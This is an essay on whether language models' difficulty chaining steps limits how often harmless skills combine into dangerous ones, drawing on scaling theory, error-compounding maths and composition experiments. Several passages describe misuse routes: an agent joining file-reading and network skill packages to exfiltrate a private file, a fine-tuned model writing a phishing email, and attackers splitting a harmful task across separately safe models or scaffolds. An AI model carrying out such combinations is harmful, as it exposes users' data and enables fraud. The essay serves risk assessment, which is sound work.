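# Whether compositional weakness in language models limits how often benign skills combine into hazards

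## What it means for harmless skills to combine into a danger

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn many skills from their training text. They can write code, summarise a scientific paper, imitate a formal tone or explain how a password reset works. Nearly all of these skills are harmless alone, but some are dangerous when combined, and a developer who tests them one at a time can miss the danger.

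The danger depends partly on how well models combine what they know. Models often fail at tasks with many steps even when they can do each step separately, and this weakness may prevent them from carrying out many dangerous combinations. But larger models have combined sets of skills that are very unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, and the number of possible sets is very large. It is not yet known whether the weakness permanently reduces the number of dangerous combinations a model can carry out or only delays them until models improve.

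### Skills, compositions and dangerous combinations

A *skill* is an ability that a model has learned. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which tests how many skills a model can show in one short text, uses a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, that each have a Wikipedia entry or listing. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) defines a model's competence at a skill as the fraction of questions it answers correctly about passages that require that skill. Competence at a set of skills is defined the same way, using passages that require all of them.

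Agents, which are language models that act through software tools, can load add-ons containing instructions and scripts. The makers of these add-ons also call them "skills", which can cause confusion. *Skill package* is a clearer name because the add-ons are software that a user installs.

*Composition* means using several skills or steps together so that the result depends on all of them. A Skill-Mix answer uses skills side by side. For example, two sentences about sewing might have to contain a metaphor and a red herring, but a weak metaphor need not spoil the red herring. In long multiplication, each step uses results from earlier steps. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents such tasks as graphs, with nodes for intermediate results and arrows showing which later calculations use them. An early mistake can therefore ruin the final answer. A model may be good at combining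 skills in a paragraph but still poor at long chains of steps.

A *dangerous combination* is a set of skills or tools, each harmless alone, that together can cause serious harm. Writing a clear email, appealing to authority and using technical jargon are ordinary skills, but a fraudster writing a scam email needs all three. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, gave small models extra training on short texts that each combined a few skills, then asked one of them, Llama-2-13B-Chat, for an email combining these three. The model wrote as a renowned sushi master and urged sushi lovers to click a download link. Before the extra training, it could not fulfil the request. However, the prompt described "email writing" as the writing of urgent messages that request personal information, so one of the skills was already partly harmful.

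Whether a skill counts as harmless depends on the rule used to check it. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out an explicit rule for skill packages. It lists eight things a package might be able to do, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and ten forbidden patterns of these abilities. A package that only reads files passes, and so does one that only sends data over a network. An agent that has both can read a private file and send it away, which matches a forbidden pattern. Wang and colleagues warn that "safe" here means only that a package completes none of the ten patterns on its own, not that it is benign.

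Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two sets of capabilities can reach a forbidden outcome when joined, even if neither can reach it alone. He uses "capabilities" broadly to include models, software services, tools and even human-assisted processes. The proof needs only two ingredients, a forbidden result, and a rule that produces the result when both ingredients are present.

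In Spera's framework, every subset of a safe set is safe, so a dangerous set stays dangerous whatever skills are added to it. (Real skills may not behave this way, since an ability to spot fraud might cancel a danger.) A single dangerous pair among 1,000 skills therefore appears in 497,503 different sets of four, and counting every dangerous set of four would record nearly half a million dangers where there is one. Counting only minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that become safe when any single member is removed, avoids this problem. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) defines these sets formally within the same framework.

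### Where the combining happens

Skills can combine inside the model when it draws on several from its training to answer a single request. Arora and Goyal point out that the number of possible sets of k skills grows as the kth power of the number of skills, so it soon exceeds the size of any training corpus. A model that is competent at even a tenth of those sets must be handling many that it never saw in training. But a model may also fail to combine just two skills. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports models that could perform each of two operations separately but could not give the result of applying one after the other.

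The danger can also arise from combining the tools available to a model. The assessment then needs to cover all the packages an agent can use in one session, because inspecting each one separately will miss what they make possible together. Wang and colleagues assumed an agent with free access to everything a user had installed. Isolating packages from each other, or requiring confirmation before each use, would limit what the agent could combine.

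The third place is the person or software directing the model. A person can divide a project into innocent-looking pieces, give each piece to a model and assemble the answers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) shows that this can work even if every model is safe when tested alone. Software can do the same. Programmers usually surround a model with a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools, memory, checks and repeated attempts. A scaffold can pass the output of one step to the next without the model ever receiving the whole task.

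Evidence that language models compose skills poorly is directly relevant when the model has to combine the skills internally. It is less relevant when the model uses tools, because ordinary software reliably carries results from one step to the next, and least relevant when a person combines the model's outputs.

### A simple count

A rough account of the danger needs four factors. Let N be the number of skills a model has, and k the number that a combination requires. The expected number of dangerous combinations that someone or something carries out is

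**C(N,k) × h × s × a**

Here C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k skills out of N. The *danger share*, h, is the fraction of those choices that are dangerous. The factor s is the chance that the model succeeds at a dangerous combination once it tries, and a is the chance that anyone or anything attempts it. Refusing a request lowers a, because the attempt never starts, while failing partway through an attempt lowers s.

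Yu and colleagues used 1,000 skills to show how fast the first factor grows. There are about 4.1×10^10 ways to choose four skills from 1,000 and about 8.3×10^12 ways to choose five, so a fifth skill multiplies the number of combinations by about 199. Suppose a model gets each skill in a combination right only half the time (p = 0.5). If the chances are independent, s = p^k, and adding the fifth skill only halves s.

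| Skills needed (k) | Combinations of 1,000 skills | Success (s) at p = 0.5 | Combinations × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0×10^5 | 0.25 | 1.2×10^5 |
| 3 | 1.7×10^8 | 0.125 | 2.1×10^7 |
| 4 | 4.1×10^10 | 0.063 | 2.6×10^9 |
| 5 | 8.3×10^12 | 0.031 | 2.6×10^11 |

The last column rises about a hundredfold between four skills and five, despite the model's poor accuracy. Even at p = 0.01, the product would keep rising until k reached 9. The size of the effect depends on N. With the 101 skills in the Skill-Mix list, adding a fifth skill multiplies the number of combinations by about 19 and the product at p = 0.5 by about 10.

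This is an illustration rather than an estimate, and its results depend on the danger share h. If h is the same for five skills as for four, there are a hundred times as many five-skill dangers as four-skill dangers. If h falls a thousandfold, there are only a tenth as many. A steep fall is plausible because most random sets of five skills are unrelated, and a minimal dangerous set must need every one of its members, which rules out adding an unnecessary fifth skill to four dangerous ones. Combinatorics also sets an upper bound. Since no minimal set contains another, the LYM inequality implies that the danger shares for all values of k add up to at most one. That bound is loose enough to permit a share of 1% at k = 5, or some 83 billion dangerous combinations. Wang and colleagues have measured the share for pairs of skill packages, but a figure for pairs does not show how far h falls for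 combinations that need four or five.

The attempt factor, a, can also offset much of the growth, because people and programs make a limited number of attempts. At a billion random attempts a day, it would take more than twenty years to make as many attempts as there are five-skill sets. When use is undirected, a therefore shrinks roughly as fast as C(N,k) grows, and the number of dangers carried out depends on the number of attempts and on h and s, however many combinations remain untried.

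Attackers, however, look for combinations that are harmful and that the model handles well, so s and a tend to be high for the same combinations. Multiplying the average s by the average a then understates the result. The large first factor matters for accidental harm mainly because nobody can test every combination in advance, and for deliberate misuse because it gives attackers more combinations to search.

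### Limit, delay and a different bottleneck

The two answers under test, *limit* and *delay*, are claims about s. If *limit* is right, some dangerous combinations stay out of reach however much models improve, and s for those combinations remains at or near zero. If *delay* is right, s is low because *step accuracy*, the probability p that a model gets one step right, is still too low, and the combinations come into reach once p passes a threshold. A model's failure on a long task today is consistent with both answers. To tell them apart, we need to know how s changes as models improve and whether it levels off.

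Prominent researchers have defended the view that the limit is inherent. Dziri and colleagues hypothesized that transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, may have inherent limitations on complex compositional tasks with novel patterns, because early errors spread. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). He said that errors accumulate with every word a model produces and that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He has since left Meta to build a different kind of system, and in July 2026 he still held that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, extend the limit to agents, arguing that beyond a certain complexity language models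 can neither carry out a task nor verify that someone has carried it out correctly. The claim about verification matters because checking is the obvious remedy for errors.

These claims are narrower than the word "limit" suggests. LeCun exempts redesigned systems in a parenthesis. Dziri and colleagues wrote of models used "out-of-the-box" and recommended adding planning modules or methods that refine a first answer. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of the theory, places the barrier in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. In principle, models can overcome it by writing out intermediate steps or using added memory. LeCun's calculation also assumes that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions that assumption. A limit on the model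 alone would therefore protect people only if it also held for the model inside its scaffold. It would also have to apply at the values of k where dangers lie, since a limit at fifty steps would not prevent a danger that takes four.

The case for delay also starts from accumulating error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if small error rates ruin long tasks, small improvements must make those tasks feasible. They measure *horizon length*, the number of steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no errors falls below a set level, usually 50%. In their simplified model, this length rises sharply once step accuracy passes about 80%, so progress that looks negligible on short tests can make much longer tasks feasible.

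A similar effect may arise during training. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a paper on image-generating models, treats a combined ability as appearing only after a model has learned every part. For an ability with five parts, raising the chance that the model has learned each part from 50% to 95% raises the chance that it has the whole ability from about 3% to 77%. On this account, a dangerous combination could seem unattainable for a long time and then appear quickly. The calculation assumes that a model can combine parts once it has learned them, which defenders of an inherent limit deny.

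On a third view, if a person or a scaffold joins the pieces, the model's own ability to combine them is not the binding constraint. The model needs only to do each piece well, and its failures on long unaided tasks are weak evidence about the risk. The constraint may also lie in a rather than s. Wang and colleagues gave several models the same request to download and run a program, with the same skill packages available. One model complied, another stopped after the download and a third refused. When they kept the request fixed and changed only the packages, compliance was highest with no packages. The packages determined what was possible, but the outcome in that test depended on the model's willingness to act on an explicit request.

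## Mathematical arguments for decay and for growth

### Error compounding and horizon length

LeCun's argument that language models need a major redesign rests on a short calculation. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose each token has the same small chance e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and the model never recovers once that happens. An answer of t tokens then stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)^t, which falls towards zero as t grows, however small e is. If e is one in a thousand, about 37% of answers are still acceptable after 1,000 tokens and fewer than 1% after 5,000.

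The same calculation applies to the steps of a task. With step accuracy p, a model completes t steps with probability p^t, just as it completes a combination of k skills with probability p^k. This fall in overall success is *error compounding*. Horizon length, H, is the number of steps at which success drops to a chosen level s, so

p^H = s, which gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore **H = ln(s) / ln(p)**.

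For a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), a step accuracy p of 0.9 gives a horizon of about 7 steps, 0.99 gives about 69 and 0.999 gives about 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer when p is close to 1, because ln(p) is then close to −(1 − p).

| Step accuracy (p) | Steps at 95% success | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 5% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | less than 1 | 7 | 28 |
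| 0.99 | 5 | 69 | 298 |
| 0.999 | 51 | 693 | 2,994 |

The right value of s depends on who is using the model. A company running a process unattended may need it to work 95% of the time, which at p = 0.99 limits the process to 5 steps. An attacker who can try again and recognise a success may accept 5%, which allows almost 300 steps with the same model.

The formula is as consistent with a delay as with a permanent limit. At any fixed p below 1, sufficiently long tasks will usually fail, but a task of any given length becomes feasible if p gets close enough to 1. A four-step task succeeds half the time once p reaches 84%, a fifty-step task at 98.6%, and a thousand-step task at 99.93%. A permanent limit would require a ceiling on p, and LeCun's calculation does not establish one because it takes the error rate as given. Even a ceiling would leave short tasks feasible. If p stayed at 99%, tasks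 of more than 69 steps would usually fail, but four-step tasks would succeed 96% of the time.

Small gains in accuracy also lengthen the horizon much more when accuracy is already high. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about a fifth of a step, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the horizon from 34 steps to 69. Sinha and colleagues inverted the formula to find the accuracy that a steadily doubling horizon would require. If the horizon starts at one step, p must rise from 0.50 to 0.71 for the first doubling, then to 0.84, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98, with each doubling needing a smaller gain than the last.

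### Three assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that p stays constant through the task, and that the model never corrects itself. Dropping an assumption can raise or lower the result, depending on which one is dropped.

Assuming that errors are independent tends to make the formula's predictions too low. When errors cluster in particular tasks, long tasks succeed more often than the average step accuracy suggests. For example, if a model is perfect on half of all tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half, its average step accuracy is 95%, and the formula predicts that it will complete 7.7% of fifty-step tasks. It would actually complete just over 50%, nearly all of them from the half on which it makes no mistakes.

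The formula can be too optimistic because it assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. If accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95% per step to produce that decline.

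To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns. When they filled it with correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Inserting mistakes lowered it further, and the drop grew with the number of mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not. Accuracy therefore does decline within a task, but the decline depends on how a developer trains and runs the model.

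Self-correction could matter most. If a model finds and repairs a share r of its errors, the effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). At p = 0.99, repairing nine errors in ten lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693. Correction can also come from outside the model, as in formal mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Lean rejects a proof if a single step is invalid, so a long proof would almost never pass if errors accumulated. But Lean also shows where the fault is, and the author can try again. Few real tasks have a checker that strict, so r will usually be lower outside mathematics and programming.

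### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

The architecture could still impose a permanent ceiling. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and goes through them once for each token it writes, so a harder question gets no extra layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions through several *attention heads*, each of which takes a weighted average.

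In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied what this means for *function composition*, the simplest form of chaining. In one of their examples, the prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771, and the model must give the birthday of Frédéric's father. In the general problem, the prompt lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n people, and the model must give the profession of John's mother.

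A single layer must sometimes fail to combine facts from two lists if the number of entries, n, is large enough. The proof models the layer as three people. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him who John's mother is, but Faye doesn't know which profession he needs, so she must send her whole list, which takes about n log₂ n bits. An attention head can carry much less than that, because it combines all the facts on Faye's list into one averaged set of numbers. If the heads together can carry fewer than n log₂ n bits, the layer must answer some questions incorrectly.

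The theorem applies only to long lists. A layer with 96 heads, each passing on 128 numbers at 16-bit precision, can carry about 198,000 bits, so each list must have more than about 14,000 entries. With lists twice that long, the theorem guarantees errors on at least 18% of questions. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof does not work for more than one layer. Real models have many layers, so one can find John's mother and the next can look up her profession.

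*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* covers later work that partly closes this gap. Chen, Peng and Wu showed in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs width that grows as a power of the input length to compose a long enough chain of functions exactly. Extra width is therefore an inefficient substitute for extra layers. This result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but it also applies only to a single pass.

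Peng and colleagues also gave an argument that covers any fixed number of layers. They showed that a computer can reproduce a transformer's pass using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, which is enough to store a few pointers into the text. Computer scientists call the class of problems solvable with this little memory L. The larger class NL contains the problems solvable with the same memory if the computer may also guess and needs only one series of guesses to succeed. Most believe that the two classes differ. If they do, no transformer can reliably solve every case of *derivability*, the problem of determining whether any sequence of permitted moves leads from a starting point to a goal, in a single pass. Derivability is an abstract version of planning, so this limit would bear on dangerous tasks that require a plan.

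The result has little bearing on short plans because it applies only when the number of steps exceeds roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length, which is about 20 for a prompt of a million tokens. It also holds only for problems above some unknown size.

Another weakness of the argument is that it depends on a conjecture. The exponential-time hypothesis was also widely used as a basis for proofs that other problems are hard. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that refuting the hypothesis removes its support for those results but does not make them false. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an internal OpenAI model, includes a proof that randomness does not let computers with logarithmic memory solve more problems. NL involves the same kind of memory, but it allows guessing, which is a different power from randomness. Neither the refutation nor this proof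 settles whether L and NL differ.

These theorems are also easy to apply to tasks they do not cover. Peng and colleagues present long multiplication, one of the tasks on which Dziri and colleagues saw models fail, as a case of evaluating an arithmetic circuit. Evaluating any circuit it is given is hard for a machine with little memory, but multiplication needs only one family of circuits, which mathematicians know how to build with a fixed number of layers.

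The survey makes a similar mistake about addition when it treats a carry as a message that moves one position per layer, which would prevent a model with too few layers from adding long numbers. A circuit of fixed depth can compute the carries for all positions at once, because a carry reaches a position exactly when some position to its right produces one and every position in between passes it on. If a model fails at long addition or multiplication, the cause may be its training rather than a barrier in the architecture.

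### Why writing out the steps changes the result

All these limits apply to a single pass, but a model that writes out its working, a practice called *chain of thought*, makes many passes. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later passes can use intermediate results. For the question about Chopin, the model can first write that his father was Nicolas and then look up when Nicolas was born.

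Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) examines how much computational power a transformer gains by writing out intermediate steps. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, the gain is modest if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can recognise every *regular language*, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can detect, such as whether a sentence contains an even number of negations. The survey also describes a 2024 result by Li and colleagues that T written steps are enough to simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates. An ordinary computer program that finishes in a reasonable time can be converted into a circuit of reasonable size, so with enough steps, the transformer's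 fixed number of layers no longer rules out any practical computation.

Peng and colleagues proved that when a single layer composes a long series of functions, the number of written steps it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of functions. The model therefore has to write more, but it can still compose them. A person working on paper would also write a line for each function.

These theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a trained model will get each step right. Chain of thought lets a model answer in t steps what its architecture prevented it from answering in one pass, but its success then depends on p^t. This links the two arguments for decay, but the second does not provide the ceiling on p that the first requires.

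The survey also suggests that a ceiling could come from what it calls exactness. Neural networks learn smooth functions, while arithmetic and logic contain sudden jumps. For example, adding 1 instead of 0 to 999 changes every digit of the answer. The survey argues that a small error ε in each step can grow to L^k × ε after k steps, where L is a number above 1 that measures how strongly each step magnifies errors. But this expression is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller. Writing out the steps also interrupts the growth. When a model writes the digit 7, the next pass receives an exact 7, and any numerical error too small to change that choice disappears. The model can still write the wrong digit, and the probability of that is the 1 − p in the horizon formula.

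Recent results also weaken the survey's empirical case. The survey cites scores of 23% for Gemini 3 Pro on one set of hard mathematics problems and 29% for GPT 5.2 Pro on another, and attributes both to the difficulty of discrete reasoning. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to combinatorial problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists that proof with a machine-checked version, alongside dozens of other results in combinatorics. The limits on what a transformer can do in one pass have not kept systems built on language models from long and exact reasoning.

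### How improvement can spread to combinations

The mathematical case for growth starts from how models improve in training. Arora and Goyal describe this improvement with *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to measurements of many models, without explaining how a model learns. These formulas predict a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Part of the loss never goes away, because even a perfect reader cannot know which word a writer will choose. The rest, the *excess loss*, comes from the model's shortcomings. In the formula Arora and Goyal use, increasing both the model's size and its training text tenfold roughly halves the excess loss.

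Arora and Goyal next connect excess loss to understanding, using an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that cannot tell will split its probability between the two answers, and will also predict the words that follow less accurately. Arora and Goyal assume this holds generally, so that a model's errors on multiple-choice questions about a text rise and fall with its excess loss.

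The third ingredient is a network with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires that skill. Understanding the sentence about the councilmen, for example, requires interpreting a pronoun, grasping cause and effect, and knowing something about permits and demonstrations. Each text requires m skills, which the theory assumes are drawn at random.

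Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Its error rate on some skills could be much higher than 10%, because the mistakes could all fall on texts that share those skills. Arora and Goyal's proof uses the randomness of the network to rule this out, whichever texts the model gets wrong. Each text brings in m random skills, so no large group of texts can be concentrated on a small set of skills. If each text needs eight skills, their theorem guarantees that at least 80% of skills have error rates no higher than about 31%. With sixteen skills per text, that maximum error rate falls to about 24%. With only two, the theorem guarantees nothing at this error level.

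To extend the result to combinations of skills, Arora and Goyal treat k random texts as one long text, which counts as a failure if the model makes a mistake anywhere in it. If each original text draws on m skills, the long text draws on km, which can be regrouped into m random sets of k. The long text is also up to k times as likely to contain a mistake. If the model's loss then falls to 1/k of its old value, the failure rate for long texts returns to the original rate for single texts, and the guarantee for single skills extends to sets of k skills.

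A tenfold scale-up halves the excess loss and so doubles k, the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. A model that was reasonably good at single skills becomes equally good at pairs after one scale-up, at sets of four after two, and at sets of eight after three. Arora and Goyal imagine a model that is competent at 10,000 separate skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three scale-ups, it has trained on 10 trillion tokens and can handle most sets of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such sets, so only a tiny fraction of them can have appeared in its training data.

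Growth in k, the number of skills combined, is slower than "tenfold" suggests. The computing power needed for training rises with both the size of the model and the amount of text, so each doubling of k takes about a hundred times as much. But the number of possible combinations rises much faster. With 1,000 skills, moving from sets of four to sets of eight multiplies the number of sets by about 580 million. How many of the new sets are dangerous depends on the danger share h, which the theory does not cover.

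The arguments for growth and decay use almost the same arithmetic. In the horizon formula, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can complete, and in Arora and Goyal's theory, halving the excess loss doubles the number of skills it can combine. The arguments lead to different expectations only because LeCun holds the error rate fixed while Arora and Goyal let it fall.

### How far the growth theory reaches

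The most important restriction is what the proof counts as a combination. The k texts that Arora and Goyal join can be unrelated, and no added questions link one text to another, so a model passes by handling each text correctly on its own. This matches combinations in which skills appear side by side, like the metaphor and the red herring in a Skill-Mix answer. The proof does not show that a model can use the result of one skill as the input to the next, which Peng and colleagues identify as the source of difficulty.

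The assumption of random mixing is also doubtful. In real text, knowledge of permits appears with knowledge of city councils and seldom with organic chemistry. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news or science, but their theory cannot predict how fast a model improves within each one. It guarantees competence only on texts like those in the training data. The guarantee could therefore exclude pairs of skills that almost never occur together in writing, and these may be the combinations that worry a safety tester.

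The guarantee also covers only most sets of k skills, so a particular dangerous set could be an exception. Arora and Goyal find that sets of common skills improve sooner than sets containing rare ones. A danger that needs only clear writing and persuasion should therefore appear earlier than one that needs an obscure laboratory technique.

Finally, the theory covers answering questions about a text that someone else has written, whereas carrying out a dangerous combination usually means producing something. Arora and Goyal leave the extension to writing and conversation for later work. However, their results are lower bounds, so real models may combine skills sooner than the theory requires. The theory makes it unsurprising that models handle combinations they have never seen, but it cannot show that a model can carry out any particular dangerous one.

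### Why a chain can begin to work abruptly

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues tested whether a combined ability appears only once a model has learned every part. They trained small image generators on artificial pictures, varying features such as shape, colour and size separately and leaving some combinations out of training. The models' success on the missing combinations depended on the product of their success on each feature, so it stayed low for much of training and then rose quickly. Combinations with rarer features took longer to appear.

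The same multiplication applies to a chain that works only when every part works, and the size of the effect depends on the chain's length.

| Accuracy on each part (p) | 4 parts | 20 parts | 50 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 82% | 61% |

As p rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the success rate for a four-part chain a little more than doubles, while the rate for a twenty-part chain rises from 1% to 82%. At p = 0.80, 50 tests of the twenty-part chain would more likely than not produce no successes.

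In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparently sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score them. If an arithmetic answer counts only when every digit is right, the score can stay near zero and then rise sharply, but the same models improve smoothly if close answers get credit. Arora and Goyal similarly write that researchers now generally accept that performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale.

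Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a good reason to doubt that anything sudden happens inside the model. It is less reassuring about danger, because harm often requires every step to succeed. An intruder who completes nineteen of the twenty steps needed to steal a file does not have the file. The smooth and abrupt scores describe the same model, but the abrupt score tracks this kind of harm more closely. The argument is more useful for forecasting, because measuring each step separately can reveal progress long before the model can complete the whole chain.

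However, an average over the parts may not be enough. Suppose a model gets nineteen parts of a chain right 99% of the time and the remaining part only 2% of the time. The chain succeeds less than 2% of the time. If the weak part improves to 90%, the chain's success rate rises to 74%, while the average accuracy of the parts rises only from 94% to 99%. In this case the jump is not just an effect of scoring, because the model had lacked an ability that the whole chain depended on.

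These calculations also assume that the model always passes results correctly from one part to the next. If it does so with probability c at each join, a chain of k parts has k − 1 joins and succeeds with probability p^k × c^(k−1). A model that gets each part right 99% of the time and each join right 80% of the time completes a twenty-part chain about 1% of the time.

If composition were a permanent weakness, c would stop rising while p continued to improve. If c stayed at 0.8 and every part became perfect, twenty-part chains would still fail about 99% of the time. Four-part chains, with only three joins, would succeed 51% of the time.

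## Experiments in which models fail to combine steps

Experiments can help show whether c, the chance that a model correctly passes a result from one part of a task to the next, stops rising. The most useful ones test the parts and the whole task separately, because a model may fail a long task by being bad at one of its parts. Researchers have run such tests on arithmetic, logic puzzles, questions that join two facts, and simple instructions repeated many times.

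### Multiplication and pattern matching

In 2023 Dziri and colleagues chose three tasks whose difficulty they could raise gradually. The first was multiplying two numbers of up to five digits each. The second was Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. In the third, the model received a list of whole numbers and had to select those with the largest possible sum without selecting two neighbours. For each problem they drew the graph of calculations and measured its depth (the longest chain of results that depend on one another) and its width (roughly, how many results a solver must keep track of at once).

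GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, solved 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers, and ChatGPT solved 55%. On the largest problems in all three tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero. To test whether lack of practice explained this, the researchers gave an older model, GPT-3, extra training on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 number lists and 41,000 puzzles. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it on fully written-out working produced the same pattern, with complete failure on deeper or wider problems. Because small networks sometimes begin to generalise late, the researchers also continued training on multiplication long after the model had stopped improving, but neither of the two runs, one of which cost $50,000, helped.

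Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of each problem to pieces they had seen in training. They counted how often each intermediate result in an answer, together with all the calculations leading to it, appeared in the training data. These sequences appeared much more often when the final answer was right. The models also learned shortcuts. For example, the last digit of 347 × 26 depends only on 7 × 6, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. When one model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its training, 82% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working. It had probably memorised some of these answers.

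The evidence for matching is a correlation, and the researchers could not look inside the models to see what method they used. Most of the wrong intermediate results they counted were correct calculations on wrong inputs carried over from an earlier mistake. The horizon formula already accounts for such errors, so they can be explained more simply, without assuming a separate weakness in joining steps.

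The paper's theoretical argument adds one term to LeCun's calculation. Let e be the chance that a correct result is followed by a mistake, and g the chance that a wrong result is followed by a correct one. If s is the chance of being right after one step, the chance after the next is

(1 − e) × s + g × (1 − s),

which settles at **g / (g + e)** as the task gets longer. Dziri and colleagues assume that g is much smaller than e, because a wrong number rarely leads to the right answer by luck, and success therefore falls almost to zero. But a model that checks its work can recover on purpose. If e is 1% and g is 9%, success settles at 90%, however long the task is. The proof therefore predicts failure only for a model that seldom notices its mistakes.

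### The same tasks in newer models

The best-known of these results is now out of date. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any working. Frontier models still fail at five-digit multiplication under that restriction. This failure is probably due to training, since the architecture does not rule out long multiplication.

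Letting a model write out its working makes a much larger difference. In an October 2025 comparison, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reports that GPT-5 scored 97.8% on multiplication with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. The benefit was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 20.6% to 42.2%.

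Even addition becomes less reliable as the numbers get longer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found this in every frontier model they tested. In most of the errors, the model either added digits from different columns, often because of how it split long numbers into tokens, or failed to carry. Together these mistakes account for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying mistakes look like independent random failures, which is what the horizon formula assumes.

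Models had improved less on logic puzzles by early 2025. *ZebraLogic* (2025) tested them on 1,000 puzzles similar to Einstein's riddle and found that accuracy still dropped steeply as the puzzles became more complex. Using larger models did little to prevent this. Taking more samples from a model helped slightly, while letting it reason for longer and revise earlier choices helped much more.

### Joining two facts

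The shortest possible test of composition has two steps. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked models in the GPT-3 family questions that required combining two facts. The models often answered a separate question about each fact correctly but still got the combined question wrong. The researchers used the term *compositionality gap* for the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both parts correctly.

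*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* repeated the test on newer models and a wider range of tasks, such as going from a book to its author's birth year, or from a word to the Spanish for its opposite. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a new case. The table shows the gap over four of the tasks.

| Model | Type | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | Standard | 72% |
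| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | Standard | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | Standard | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | Standard | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 49% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 18% |

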